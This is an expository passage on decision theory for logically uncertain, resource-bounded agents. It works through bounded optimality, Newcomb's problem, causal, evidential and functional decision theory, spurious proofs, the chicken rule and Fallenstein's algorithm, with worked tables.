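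Lipman asked whether this list of options could ever be complete. In general, even an endless series of levels is not enough, because a procedure could use a computation from every level in turn, and no single level would contain that procedure. Lipman proved that the list eventually stops growing if the modeller continues beyond the endless series, using the infinite numbers of set theory. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can resolve. The agent then takes whichever option on the complete list looks best to it.

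So we can consistently describe a limited agent as using the best decision procedure, as long as "best" means best in the agent's own view. This doesn't help Ruth choose, since the modeller builds the list and her view of the options may be wrong.

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) avoids the regress by starting from the agent's preferences after each piece of information it might receive. If these preferences meet certain conditions, they fit expected utility over a set of states, some of which may be impossible. For example, suppose someone prefers $100 to a box that is empty if a remote digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. The model must then include a state in which the box is empty, even if the digit is not 1. The model describes only what the agent chooses, so it needs no account of how the agent calculates.

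One condition is that if A is at least as informative to the agent as B, and B is at least as informative as C, then A is at least as informative as C. Lipman noted that this excludes agents with a fixed amount of time to think. Such an agent might have time to work out B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. The model therefore leaves out many agents that have to decide when to stop computing.

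### Choosing an algorithm and paying for it

Halpern and Pass have the agent choose an algorithm instead of an action, and the agent's utility depends on both the algorithm's output and the resources it uses. In one example, the agent has to say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and saying "pass" is worth 1. The agent loses 10 if the algorithm takes more than 2²⁰ steps, so a correct answer that comes too late is worth less than a quick "pass".

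Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that if the agent picks an algorithm after seeing the number, the best one immediately prints either "prime" or "not prime", but the agent doesn't know which. It may not know how long other algorithms will take either. The model therefore includes impossible states, in which a composite number is prime or an algorithm finishes sooner than it really does, and the agent assigns probabilities to these states.

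The agent can also use the model to value learning a better algorithm. If the numbers are random, only about one in 27 is prime, so an algorithm that always prints "not prime" is nearly always right and a perfect one would add little. Halpern and Pass estimate that if primes and composites are equally common, the agent's best algorithm may do little better than "pass". A fast algorithm that is always right would then be worth close to 9.

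Sometimes information is valuable only because it makes a computation shorter. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, its combination is a 40-digit binary number, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and will certainly get the secret. But the agent learns nothing about the secret itself from those digits, so a standard calculation that ignores computation would give them no value.

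Halpern and Pass also use the effort of computing to explain some apparently irrational behaviour. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian move the decision about when to stop computing from the agent to its designer. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program its machine can run has higher expected utility across the situations the designer expects it to face. The agent doesn't have to work out how long to think, because the designer has already chosen a program that balances thinking and acting as well as the machine allows.

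They illustrate the idea with a chess program on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. A program that always calculates the perfect move would lose on time. But the memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. This standard, unlike perfect play, can therefore always be met.

In simple cases, the designer can find the best program by arithmetic. Suppose several procedures could make a decision, each with a known running time and a known *quality*, meaning the expected utility of the action it recommends if the agent could take that action immediately. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each second of running time reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus the utility lost while it runs. For Ruth's first bet, suppose the 80% check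 takes 10 seconds and the full computation takes 60.

| Procedure | Quality | Net value at 0.02 per second | At 0.1 per second | At 0.3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quick check | 4 | 3.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Full computation | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | −12 |

The designer should choose the full computation when the penalty for delay is small, the quick check when it is 0.1 per second, and an immediate bet when it is 0.3 per second. If there is no penalty until a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. With 30 seconds available, that would be the quick check. If the deadline is unpredictable, the designer may do better with a sequence of procedures, so that the agent has a result to act on when time runs out.

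Designers have limited time too, so this does not remove the regress entirely, but they can do the work once for a program that will make the same kind of decision millions of times. For example, mathematicians worked out error rates for the Miller–Rabin test, so later key-generating programs do not each have to decide how many rounds to run. MacFie divides the work similarly when scoring methods of assigning probabilities. The methods have limited computing time, but whoever compares them has unlimited time, and MacFie notes that dropping this assumption would create a regress.

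There can be a best program that no one can find. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use, say, 10 hours of computing on any problem it might face. Ruth's designer avoids this difficulty only because the designer has three procedures to compare and already knows their qualities and running times.

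## Checking whether the choice and the fact are independent

Before using the simple expected-utility formula, the agent has to check that the choice and the fact are independent. A remote digit of pi is independent of Ruth's bet in every sense. The output of a program identical to the agent's own is independent of the agent's choice in one sense but not in two others, and decision theorists disagree about which sense matters.

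### Three kinds of independence

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses of independence in its chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A fact is *causally* independent of a choice if the choice does not causally influence whether the fact holds. It is *probabilistically* independent if its probability given the choice is the same as its probability without that information. It is *logically* independent if every combination of choice and fact is logically possible.

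A student deciding whether to study could study and fail, or not study and pass, so passing the exam is logically independent of studying. But studying helps cause a pass and makes one more likely, so passing is not causally or probabilistically independent of studying.

The logical test needs some adjustment for mathematical facts. If a remote digit of pi is odd, then "Ruth accepts and the digit is even" is impossible. But "Ruth declines and the digit is even" is also impossible, so the impossibility doesn't depend on her choice. The test should therefore be whether the output of her decision procedure constrains the fact. Here it doesn't, because the digit can be computed without any reference to Ruth. It does when a robot plays a game against a second robot that runs an exact copy of its program on the same input. If the first robot's program outputs "cooperate", it follows in one step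 that the copy does too.

The copy still passes the causal test, since the robots could be in sealed rooms. It fails the probabilistic test if the robot knows that the programs match.

| Fact | Causal test | Probabilistic test | Logical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student passes the exam | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A remote digit of pi is even | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An identical program cooperates | Passes | Fails | Fails |

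The probabilistic test depends on what the agent knows. If someone had rewritten the copy in another programming language, the robot might not recognise it and might treat the two outputs as unrelated.

The test applies to Ruth's choice of strategy, not to the action that results. Suppose she tells a calculator to place her bet only when the digit is even. Her strategy is the whole instruction, and the digit is still even with probability 1/2 after she adopts it. The fact therefore passes the test, even though a placed bet would prove that the digit is even.

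### One table with two answers

Suppose strategy B is better than strategy A by 1 whether or not φ holds, and both strategies do better by 10 if φ holds.

| | φ holds | φ does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 1 |

If φ has the same probability p in both rows, then

EU(A) = 10p and EU(B) = 11p + (1 − p) = 10p + 1.

B is better by 1 for every value of p. But if φ has probability 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, then

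EU(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and EU(B) = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.

A is now better by 7. More generally, A is better whenever the probability of φ given A exceeds its probability given B by more than 0.1, which is B's advantage of 1 divided by φ's value of 10.

If φ is the parity of a remote digit, the first calculation is right and the agent should choose B. If choosing A causes φ, as studying helps cause a student to pass, the second calculation is right. The dispute is about cases where choosing A is evidence for φ but does not cause it.

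### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

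Now suppose the agent is a program and the predictor made its prediction by running an exact copy of it. The unknown mathematical fact φ is then that the program outputs "take one box" when given this input. The agent is logically uncertain about φ because it has not finished deciding.

| | φ holds | φ does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

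If the agent uses the same probability for φ whichever choice it makes, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If the probability depends on its choice, the answer depends on R, the probability that the predictor is right. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × R, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that taking one box is better when R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

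### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a game between two identical deterministic programs. Each program has the information that the other is identical, and it chooses whether to cooperate or defect based only on its own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
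|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If the copy cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every p. But the two programs always do the same thing, so only two cells of the table can occur. The program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The conflict can arise even if the opponent is not an exact copy. If the opponent makes the same choice as the program with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 0.75. At q = 0.9, the values are 1.8 and 1.2. Unlike the calculation with a fixed p, this one lets the opponent's choice vary with the program's own.

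### Causal decision theory: hold the probability fixed

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an option only by what it would cause. The choice cannot cause the predictor's earlier result or the copy's output, so the probability of φ is the same in every row. The agent therefore takes both boxes and defects.

The strongest argument for this view is that the contents of the opaque box can no longer change. The textbook imagines a friend who has seen inside and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would say, so it should follow that advice.

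People who take one box usually leave richer. A causal theorist replies that people who fly business class are also richer on average, but doing so did not make them rich. On this view, the predictor gave one-boxers a better set of options, and they left $1,000 behind.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often declare one theory better without defining good performance. The paper proposes comparing the average results each theory would produce if an outside intervention made everyone in a population follow it. For a programmer who writes the code of both copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this comparison favours cooperation, since each copy gets 2 instead of 1. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that an agent already facing the boxes is answering a different question.

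The main objection is that the causal calculation makes defecting look attractive by including a case that cannot happen, in which the agent defects and its copy cooperates. The recommendation also depends on whether the agent has been copied yet. Soares and Fallenstein's longer report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), describes an agent that can rewrite its own program before someone copies it. Under causal decision theory, the agent should make itself cooperate, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate. If it can make the change only after being copied, it should not, although its preferences and the payoffs are the same.

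*ECL potential objections and FAQ* reproduces an example by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory. The example involves no predictor or copy. An agent must choose between two bets on P, the statement that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

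The choice cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 is better in both columns, so it seems a causal theorist must take Bet 1. But if the past determines the choice, anyone who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose $1, and anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

Kment concludes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, that Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, and that we need a new theory to get both right. Fusco defends causal decision theory against a related dilemma about determinism in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

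Neal gives a different defence. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that the person could not then tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and, even if she is the simulation, wants the real person to get the money. Taking one box instead of two then has a causal expected gain of

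½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

On this analysis, causal decision theory recommends taking one box because the choice and the prediction are not causally independent. This conclusion depends on the simulation caring about the real person. It does not justify cooperation between two copies that each care only about their own payoff. Neal notes that a predictor could easily duplicate a program in an artificial environment, but leaves open whether programs and people should decide in the same way.

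### Evidential decision theory: condition on the choice

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of φ given the choice, regardless of how the two are connected. It recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy. In both cases, an agent that follows it expects to get more money, which is its only goal. The theory also doesn't need an account of causation, which some philosophers consider too unclear to rely on.

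The usual objection is that a choice can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The textbook's example is a person who believes that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1 to her and avoiding cancer is worth 10.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |

These are the payoffs of strategies A and B with 10 subtracted from each. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, the evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. Under this theory, it seems she should give up a harmless pleasure, although doing so will not change her genes.

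One reply is that she already knows how much she wants to smoke. If the gene works through that desire, the choice itself gives her no further evidence about cancer, and she can smoke. Ahmed argues that this reply does not work for two agents who deliberate in the same way. An agent who knows her starting inclinations still doesn't know what she will decide, so her final choice is still evidence about the other agent's.

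Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case to avoid this reply. An agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent sends it a demand for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message. Once the demand arrives, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But an agent with this policy receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

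An agent that follows the theory can even assign negative value to information and pay to stay ignorant. In a textbook exercise, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000, a tenth of the large prize. If the agent saw the contents, it would take both boxes, which has an expected value of only $51,000 when the predictor is 95% accurate. Paying and then taking one box has an expected value of $850,000.

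A shared background also gives weaker evidence about a partner's choice than being exact copies does. Neal considers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a partner's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and defecting gains it $1,000. If the agent had already seen 1,000 similar people choose, and half had cooperated, its own choice would tell it so little about its partner that defecting would have the higher expected utility under evidential decision theory. If the partner were an exact copy, cooperating would still have the higher expected utility, no matter how many other players the agent had seen.

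### Functional decision theory: vary the shared output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third approach. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a particular output, and assumes that every other run of the procedure would have the same output. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the connection between these runs *subjunctive dependence*. In terms of the outcome table, the theory uses

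EU(s) = Σ P(φ if my procedure output s) × U(o(s, φ)).

In the game between copies, the agent compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and chooses the first. In the smoking case, the person's decision procedure did not produce her genes, so her probability of cancer is the same whichever option she chooses, and she smokes.

| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
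|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor runs a copy | Both boxes (one, on Neal's analysis) | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor checks a gene | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking, with a gene that causes cancer | Smoke | Don't smoke, unless desire is the only link | Smoke |

Functional decision theory is attractive because it gets the larger payoff from a copy without treating every correlation as something the agent controls. Its main difficulty is interpreting the phrase "if my procedure output s". A given program on a given input has only one possible output. If that output is "one box", it is as impossible for the program to output "two boxes" as it is for 298 + 587 to equal 886. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*. In classical logic, anything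 follows from a contradiction, so logic alone cannot determine what else would be true if the program's output were different. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which defends the approach, states that nobody has a general method for adding logical facts to a causal model.

### Kocurek on counterpossibles

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents can avoid this difficulty. "My decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm I happen to have, or it can mean one particular mathematical function. On the first reading, "if my algorithm recommended two boxes" describes a possible situation in which I have a different algorithm. An ordinary theory of counterfactuals can handle that, and Kocurek argues that this is enough to give the recommendations functional decision theorists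 want.

The second reading matters only if the agent is certain that it would still be running the same function even if that function had a different output. People are rarely certain of this because they don't know their own algorithms, but a program that can read its own source code might be. The difficulty is therefore most serious for artificial agents, which Kocurek notes the theory was originally meant to guide.

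Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then. One worry is that supposing a contradiction would break the rules of probability, since a statement and its negation would both have probability 1. Kocurek responds by distinguishing "not" as the agent uses it while making the supposition from "not" as the theorist uses it in stating the rules. The rules then still hold for the theorist's "not".

The agent can evaluate an impossible supposition by looking for another interpretation of its terms that makes it true, then checking what else is true under that interpretation. There are a great many such interpretations, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context. Kocurek, who prefers causal decision theory, proposes this method but says it is not yet a complete theory.

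### The dispute in 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog took the objection further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A real predictor would probably run a program similar but not identical to the agent's. There seems to be no fact about what the predictor's program would output in an impossible world where the agent's program had a different output. If functional decision theorists use the correlation between the two programs instead, they also have to count the correlation with a gene, which they wanted to ignore.

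Even deciding whether two programs are the same is difficult. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same algorithm if it means "positive". A strict test of sameness is easy to state but excludes too many programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code matches its own byte for byte, so it refuses to cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently.

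*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, tries to avoid counterpossibles. The agent starts with the causal recommendation, then looks for processes in the world that it can show match its own decision process, perhaps after relabelling inputs and outputs. The two calculators match, but a gene does not, because no test would show it changing with the decision. The agent departs from the causal recommendation only if acting on a match has higher expected utility, allowing for the chance that the match is not real.

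Suppose a robot thinks that its opponent matches it with probability m and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is worth 2m, and the causal recommendation to defect is worth 1, so the robot should cooperate if m is above 1/2. But the value of the causal recommendation depends on what the robot initially assumes about its opponent. If it assumes that the opponent cooperates half the time, defecting appears to be worth 2. Cooperating is then worth 2m + (1 − m) = 1 + m, which is never more than 2, so the robot would defect even against an opponent certain to match it. The proposal therefore needs a rule for setting the initial assumption.

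Critics also object to some of functional decision theory's recommendations. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A nearly infallible predictor has put a bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one, and it has told the agent so in a note. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb there. Bentham's Bulldog considers this absurd when the agent knows the bomb is there. The pragmatic reply is that taking the left box is like refusing to pay a ransom, a policy that discourages extortion but has a terrible result on the rare occasion when the extortionist makes a mistake.

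### Telling safe cases from disputed ones

An agent can find out whether its own decision falls under this dispute by asking four questions about φ.

1. Could the choice cause φ or prevent it? If so, the agent needs a separate probability for each strategy, and all three theories agree on this. An agent that might itself be the predictor's simulation should consider that possibility here.
2. Does φ depend on what the agent's own procedure outputs? It may do so if a predictor, copy or opponent runs the agent's program or reasons about it, or if the bet is about the agent's own behaviour. If not, and if learning which strategy the agent had chosen would leave the probability of φ unchanged, one probability is enough. Remote digits of pi and the primality of a randomly drawn number normally belong here.
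3. If the choice is evidence for φ, does the evidence come from a shared computation or from something else, such as a gene? With a shared computation, causal decision theory usually stands alone against the other two. With a gene, evidential decision theory may stand alone, unless the agent's knowledge of its own inclinations already accounts for the evidence.
4. Is the dependence strong enough to change the decision? When B is better than A by the same amount in both columns, the agent can divide that amount by what φ is worth. The result is 0.001 in Newcomb's problem and 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If switching from B to A would raise the probability of φ by less than this, B is the better choice under all three theories.

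## Calculating when the agent's own choice is one of the unknown facts

When a mathematical fact φ depends on what the agent's own procedure outputs, the agent needs a separate probability P(φ given s) for each strategy s. But if the agent is a deterministic program, "this program follows s" is a mathematical statement too. The source code determines whether it is true, just as the definition of pi determines whether a remote digit is even. Only one strategy is consistent with the code, so to compare strategies the agent has to work out what would happen if it followed a strategy that logic rules out.

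### Conditioning on probability zero

The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(φ given s) = P(φ and s) / P(s).

Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it has worked out that it will take the $5, then P(take $10) is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and ends up $10 richer. The probability that it ends up $10 richer given that it takes the $10 is therefore 0/0, so the value of taking the $10 is undefined. A logically omniscient program always has this problem, because it knows its own output in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a program with limited knowledge can have it too, if it predicts its own decision.

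The program could allow for hardware faults, so that no option has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and the program is sure to go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which would reduce its utility by 100. If it goes right, its circuits must be damaged, so it calculates the value of going right as 10 − 100 = −90. It therefore goes left and gets 5, although an undamaged program that went right would get 10. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent reasoning like this would even give up some utility to have itself reset if it found itself taking the better option.

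### The choice between 5 and 10

An agent can avoid dividing by zero by looking for proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent program that searches for a proof, in Peano arithmetic, of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 if it runs out of time. A second program, the universe, pays out whatever amount the agent takes. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes 5, even though it has the source code of both programs and would get more by taking 10.

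This follows from Löb's theorem (1955). If Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will then find a proof of the kind it is looking for, and will take 5.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
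3. The agent does not take 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 rely only on logic and the two programs' source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion that taking 10 leads to 0 is true only because the agent never takes 10. Thinking longer would not correct the mistake, since the conclusion is true.

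The result depends on how the agent searches. If it looks for any proof of what each option yields, starting with the shortest, it will quickly prove that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 10, and it will take 10. But if someone replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, these direct proofs become longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious one first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, adds that the argument from Löb's theorem works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it will find proofs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent ask what would follow if its own program carried out each strategy.)

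Checking that a proof is valid does not protect an agent from spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts any valid proof that an action is best, and so takes a bad action when someone gives it a valid but spurious proof. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

### Taking any option that it provably does not take

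Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) works it out in detail. The agent can consult an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. For each option, the agent first checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it. If so, the agent takes that option immediately. Otherwise, it finds a provable utility for each option and takes the option with the highest utility. The first step is called *playing chicken with the universe*, or the chicken rule.

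The agent never has to use the rule. If Peano arithmetic proved "the agent does not take 10", the agent would take 10, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. We assume it proves only true statements, so there is no such proof.

This also rules out the spurious proof. It is easy to prove from the universe's code that taking 10 yields 10. If there were also a proof that taking 10 yields 0, the two together would prove that the agent does not take 10, but we have just ruled out such a proof. The agent therefore finds only the correct utilities and takes 10. Slepnev used the same argument to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's program.

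Benson-Tilsen studied agents that know the order in which they check possible utilities. The only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible utility for every option. This works like the chicken rule, because if the agent provably does not take an option, then taking it provably yields the highest utility, since a false condition implies anything. The agent would then take that option.

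Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* presents a method that does not state the rule explicitly. The agent lists every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then takes the action paired with the best outcome. A spurious pair does no harm, because acting on it makes the pair's condition true, so the paired outcome must follow. A comment on the post explains that an agent using conditional probabilities still needs the explicit rule to avoid dividing by zero.

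### Fallenstein's algorithm

In 2012 Fallenstein combined the chicken rule with expected utility. The algorithm needs probabilities for sentences about its own output, so Fallenstein began by defining a set of *logical worlds*.

A logical world labels every sentence of Peano arithmetic below some fixed length true or false, in any combination. The calculation excludes every world that a theorem on a long but finite list shows to be contradictory. The remaining worlds are equally probable, and the probability of a sentence is the share of these worlds in which it is true.

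For example, a language with only two sentences, E ("the digit is even") and B, has four logical worlds. If a theorem rules out the world in which both sentences are false, the other three have probability 1/3 each. E is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

Fallenstein set the maximum length at 3^^^3 symbols, an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, and used an even larger number of theorems, so no computer could run the algorithm. Its purpose was to give a possible definition of maximising expected utility over logical possibilities that was precise enough to prove things about.

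The programmer supplies the outputs the agent may give for each input, along with a list of physical worlds the agent might be in. Each physical world has a probability p and a program U, which simulates that world and returns the agent's utility. The programmer also lists the values u that U might return. The simulation can include the agent and any copies of it, so U can call the agent's own code. The algorithm has five steps.

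1. List every strategy s, meaning every way of assigning an allowed output to each possible input.
2. For each s, calculate P(my program follows s). If this is zero for some s, give the output that s assigns to the actual input, and stop.
3. For each s, calculate EU(s) = Σ p × u × P(U returns u given that my program follows s), where the sum runs over all the physical worlds and all the values u.
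4. Choose the strategy with the highest expected utility. If there is a tie, take the first in alphabetical order.
5. Give the output that the chosen strategy assigns to the actual input.

Step 2, the chicken rule, never takes effect. One of the logical worlds labels every sentence correctly. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so no theorem can rule this world out, and it always has positive probability. Suppose step 2 found a strategy s with probability zero. The program checks strategies in the same order whatever its input, so it would follow s on every input. "My program follows s" would then be true, and the correct logical world would label it true. The strategy would therefore have positive probability, which contradicts the assumption.

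Every strategy therefore has a positive probability, so step 3 never divides by zero. All but one of the strategies are still logically impossible. A long enough list of theorems would show this, since Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that eventually stops. The algorithm can consider the other strategies only because its list is too short to rule them out.

### A remote digit and an identical program

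Suppose the program can either take a sure 6 or make a bet that pays 10 if a remote digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. The program receives no input, so it has two strategies, and there is only one physical world. Assume the prior gives "even" a probability of 1/2 whichever option the program takes. If the prior also gives each option a probability of 1/2, the logical worlds fall into four equally probable groups, one for each combination of option and parity.

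| Program's output | Digit | U returns | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Even | 10 | 1/4 |
| Bet | Odd | 0 | 1/4 |
| Take the 6 | Even | 6 | 1/4 |
| Take the 6 | Odd | 6 | 1/4 |

Neither strategy has probability zero, so the program goes on to step 3. Given that the program bets, U returns 10 or 0 with probability 1/2 each, so betting has an expected utility of 5. Taking the 6 has an expected utility of 6, so the program takes it. The probability that the program assigns to betting doesn't affect this result. If the first two rows had a probability of 1% each, betting would still have an expected utility of (0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.02 = 5.

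The programmer represents physical uncertainty separately, through p. If there were a 10% chance that the other party could not pay out on a bet, the programmer would add a second physical world with p = 0.1, in which betting always returns 0. Betting would then be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5.

Suppose the program plays the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. To compute the payoff, U calls the same code twice with the same input. It is easy to prove that the two calls give the same output, so the list of theorems rules out every logical world in which one program cooperates and the other defects.

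| Program's output | Copy's output | U returns | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | r |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 − r |

U is certain to return 2 given that the program cooperates, and 1 given that it defects. The program therefore cooperates whatever the value of r, as long as r is neither 0 nor 1, which Step 2 guarantees.

The algorithm also takes 10 rather than 5. U returns 10 in every remaining logical world where the program takes 10, because this follows easily from U's code. If the list also contained a spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0, no world where the program takes 10 would remain. Taking 10 would then have probability zero, so the program would take it at step 2, which we know cannot happen.

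### What depends on the prior

In the game against a copy, the theorems determine both conditional probabilities, so the choice of prior does not matter. The bet on the digit depends entirely on the prior. The program should bet if the probability that the digit is even, given that it bets, is above 0.6, and the theorems on the list do not determine that probability.

Giving every logical world the same probability does not guarantee a probability of 1/2. In the language with only two sentences, "even" had a probability of 2/3 only because a theorem linked it to B. If that probability held given either option, betting would be worth about 6.67 and the program would bet. In the full language, such links might cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do. Fallenstein was unsure whether the uniform prior was a good choice and accepted that it might be biased towards some kinds of sentence.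 For problems involving remote digits of pi, Fallenstein preferred to keep the logical worlds, leave the prior unspecified, and assume that it gave such digits sensible probabilities.

The probability of a sentence also depends on the maximum length and the number of theorems listed. If the maximum length is fixed, the probability eventually settles as more theorems are listed. Fallenstein did not know whether these settled values would converge as the maximum length increased.

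A prior can assign probability 1/2 to the digit being even and still mislead the program if it links the digit to the program's output. Suppose P(even) is 0.7 given that the program bets and 0.3 given that it takes the 6, with each option equally likely. The overall probability is 1/2, but betting appears to be worth 7. A sensible prior would treat the digit and the output as independent, but the algorithm does not check that its prior does so.

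The prior also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent's program is only similar to the agent's, or if the two are equivalent but the proof is too long to be on the list. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the probability that the two outputs match is above 0.75. If the prior probability of a match is 0.6 whether the agent cooperates or defects, the agent defects.

A preference for simple hypotheses can create such links between similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their universe. The agents' prior favours universes with short descriptions. Describing two similar agents takes less information than describing two unrelated ones, so under this prior an agent's own actions are evidence about what others will do, and the agent cooperates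 with its copy.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the true universe a positive probability from the start. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. Each agent ends up responding almost optimally to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about options it never takes, because it never observes their results.

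### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a choice in which a logically omniscient agent contradicts itself. The sure option always pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

| What the program chooses | Sure option pays | Risky option pays | Best option |
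|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1/2 | 1 | Risky option |
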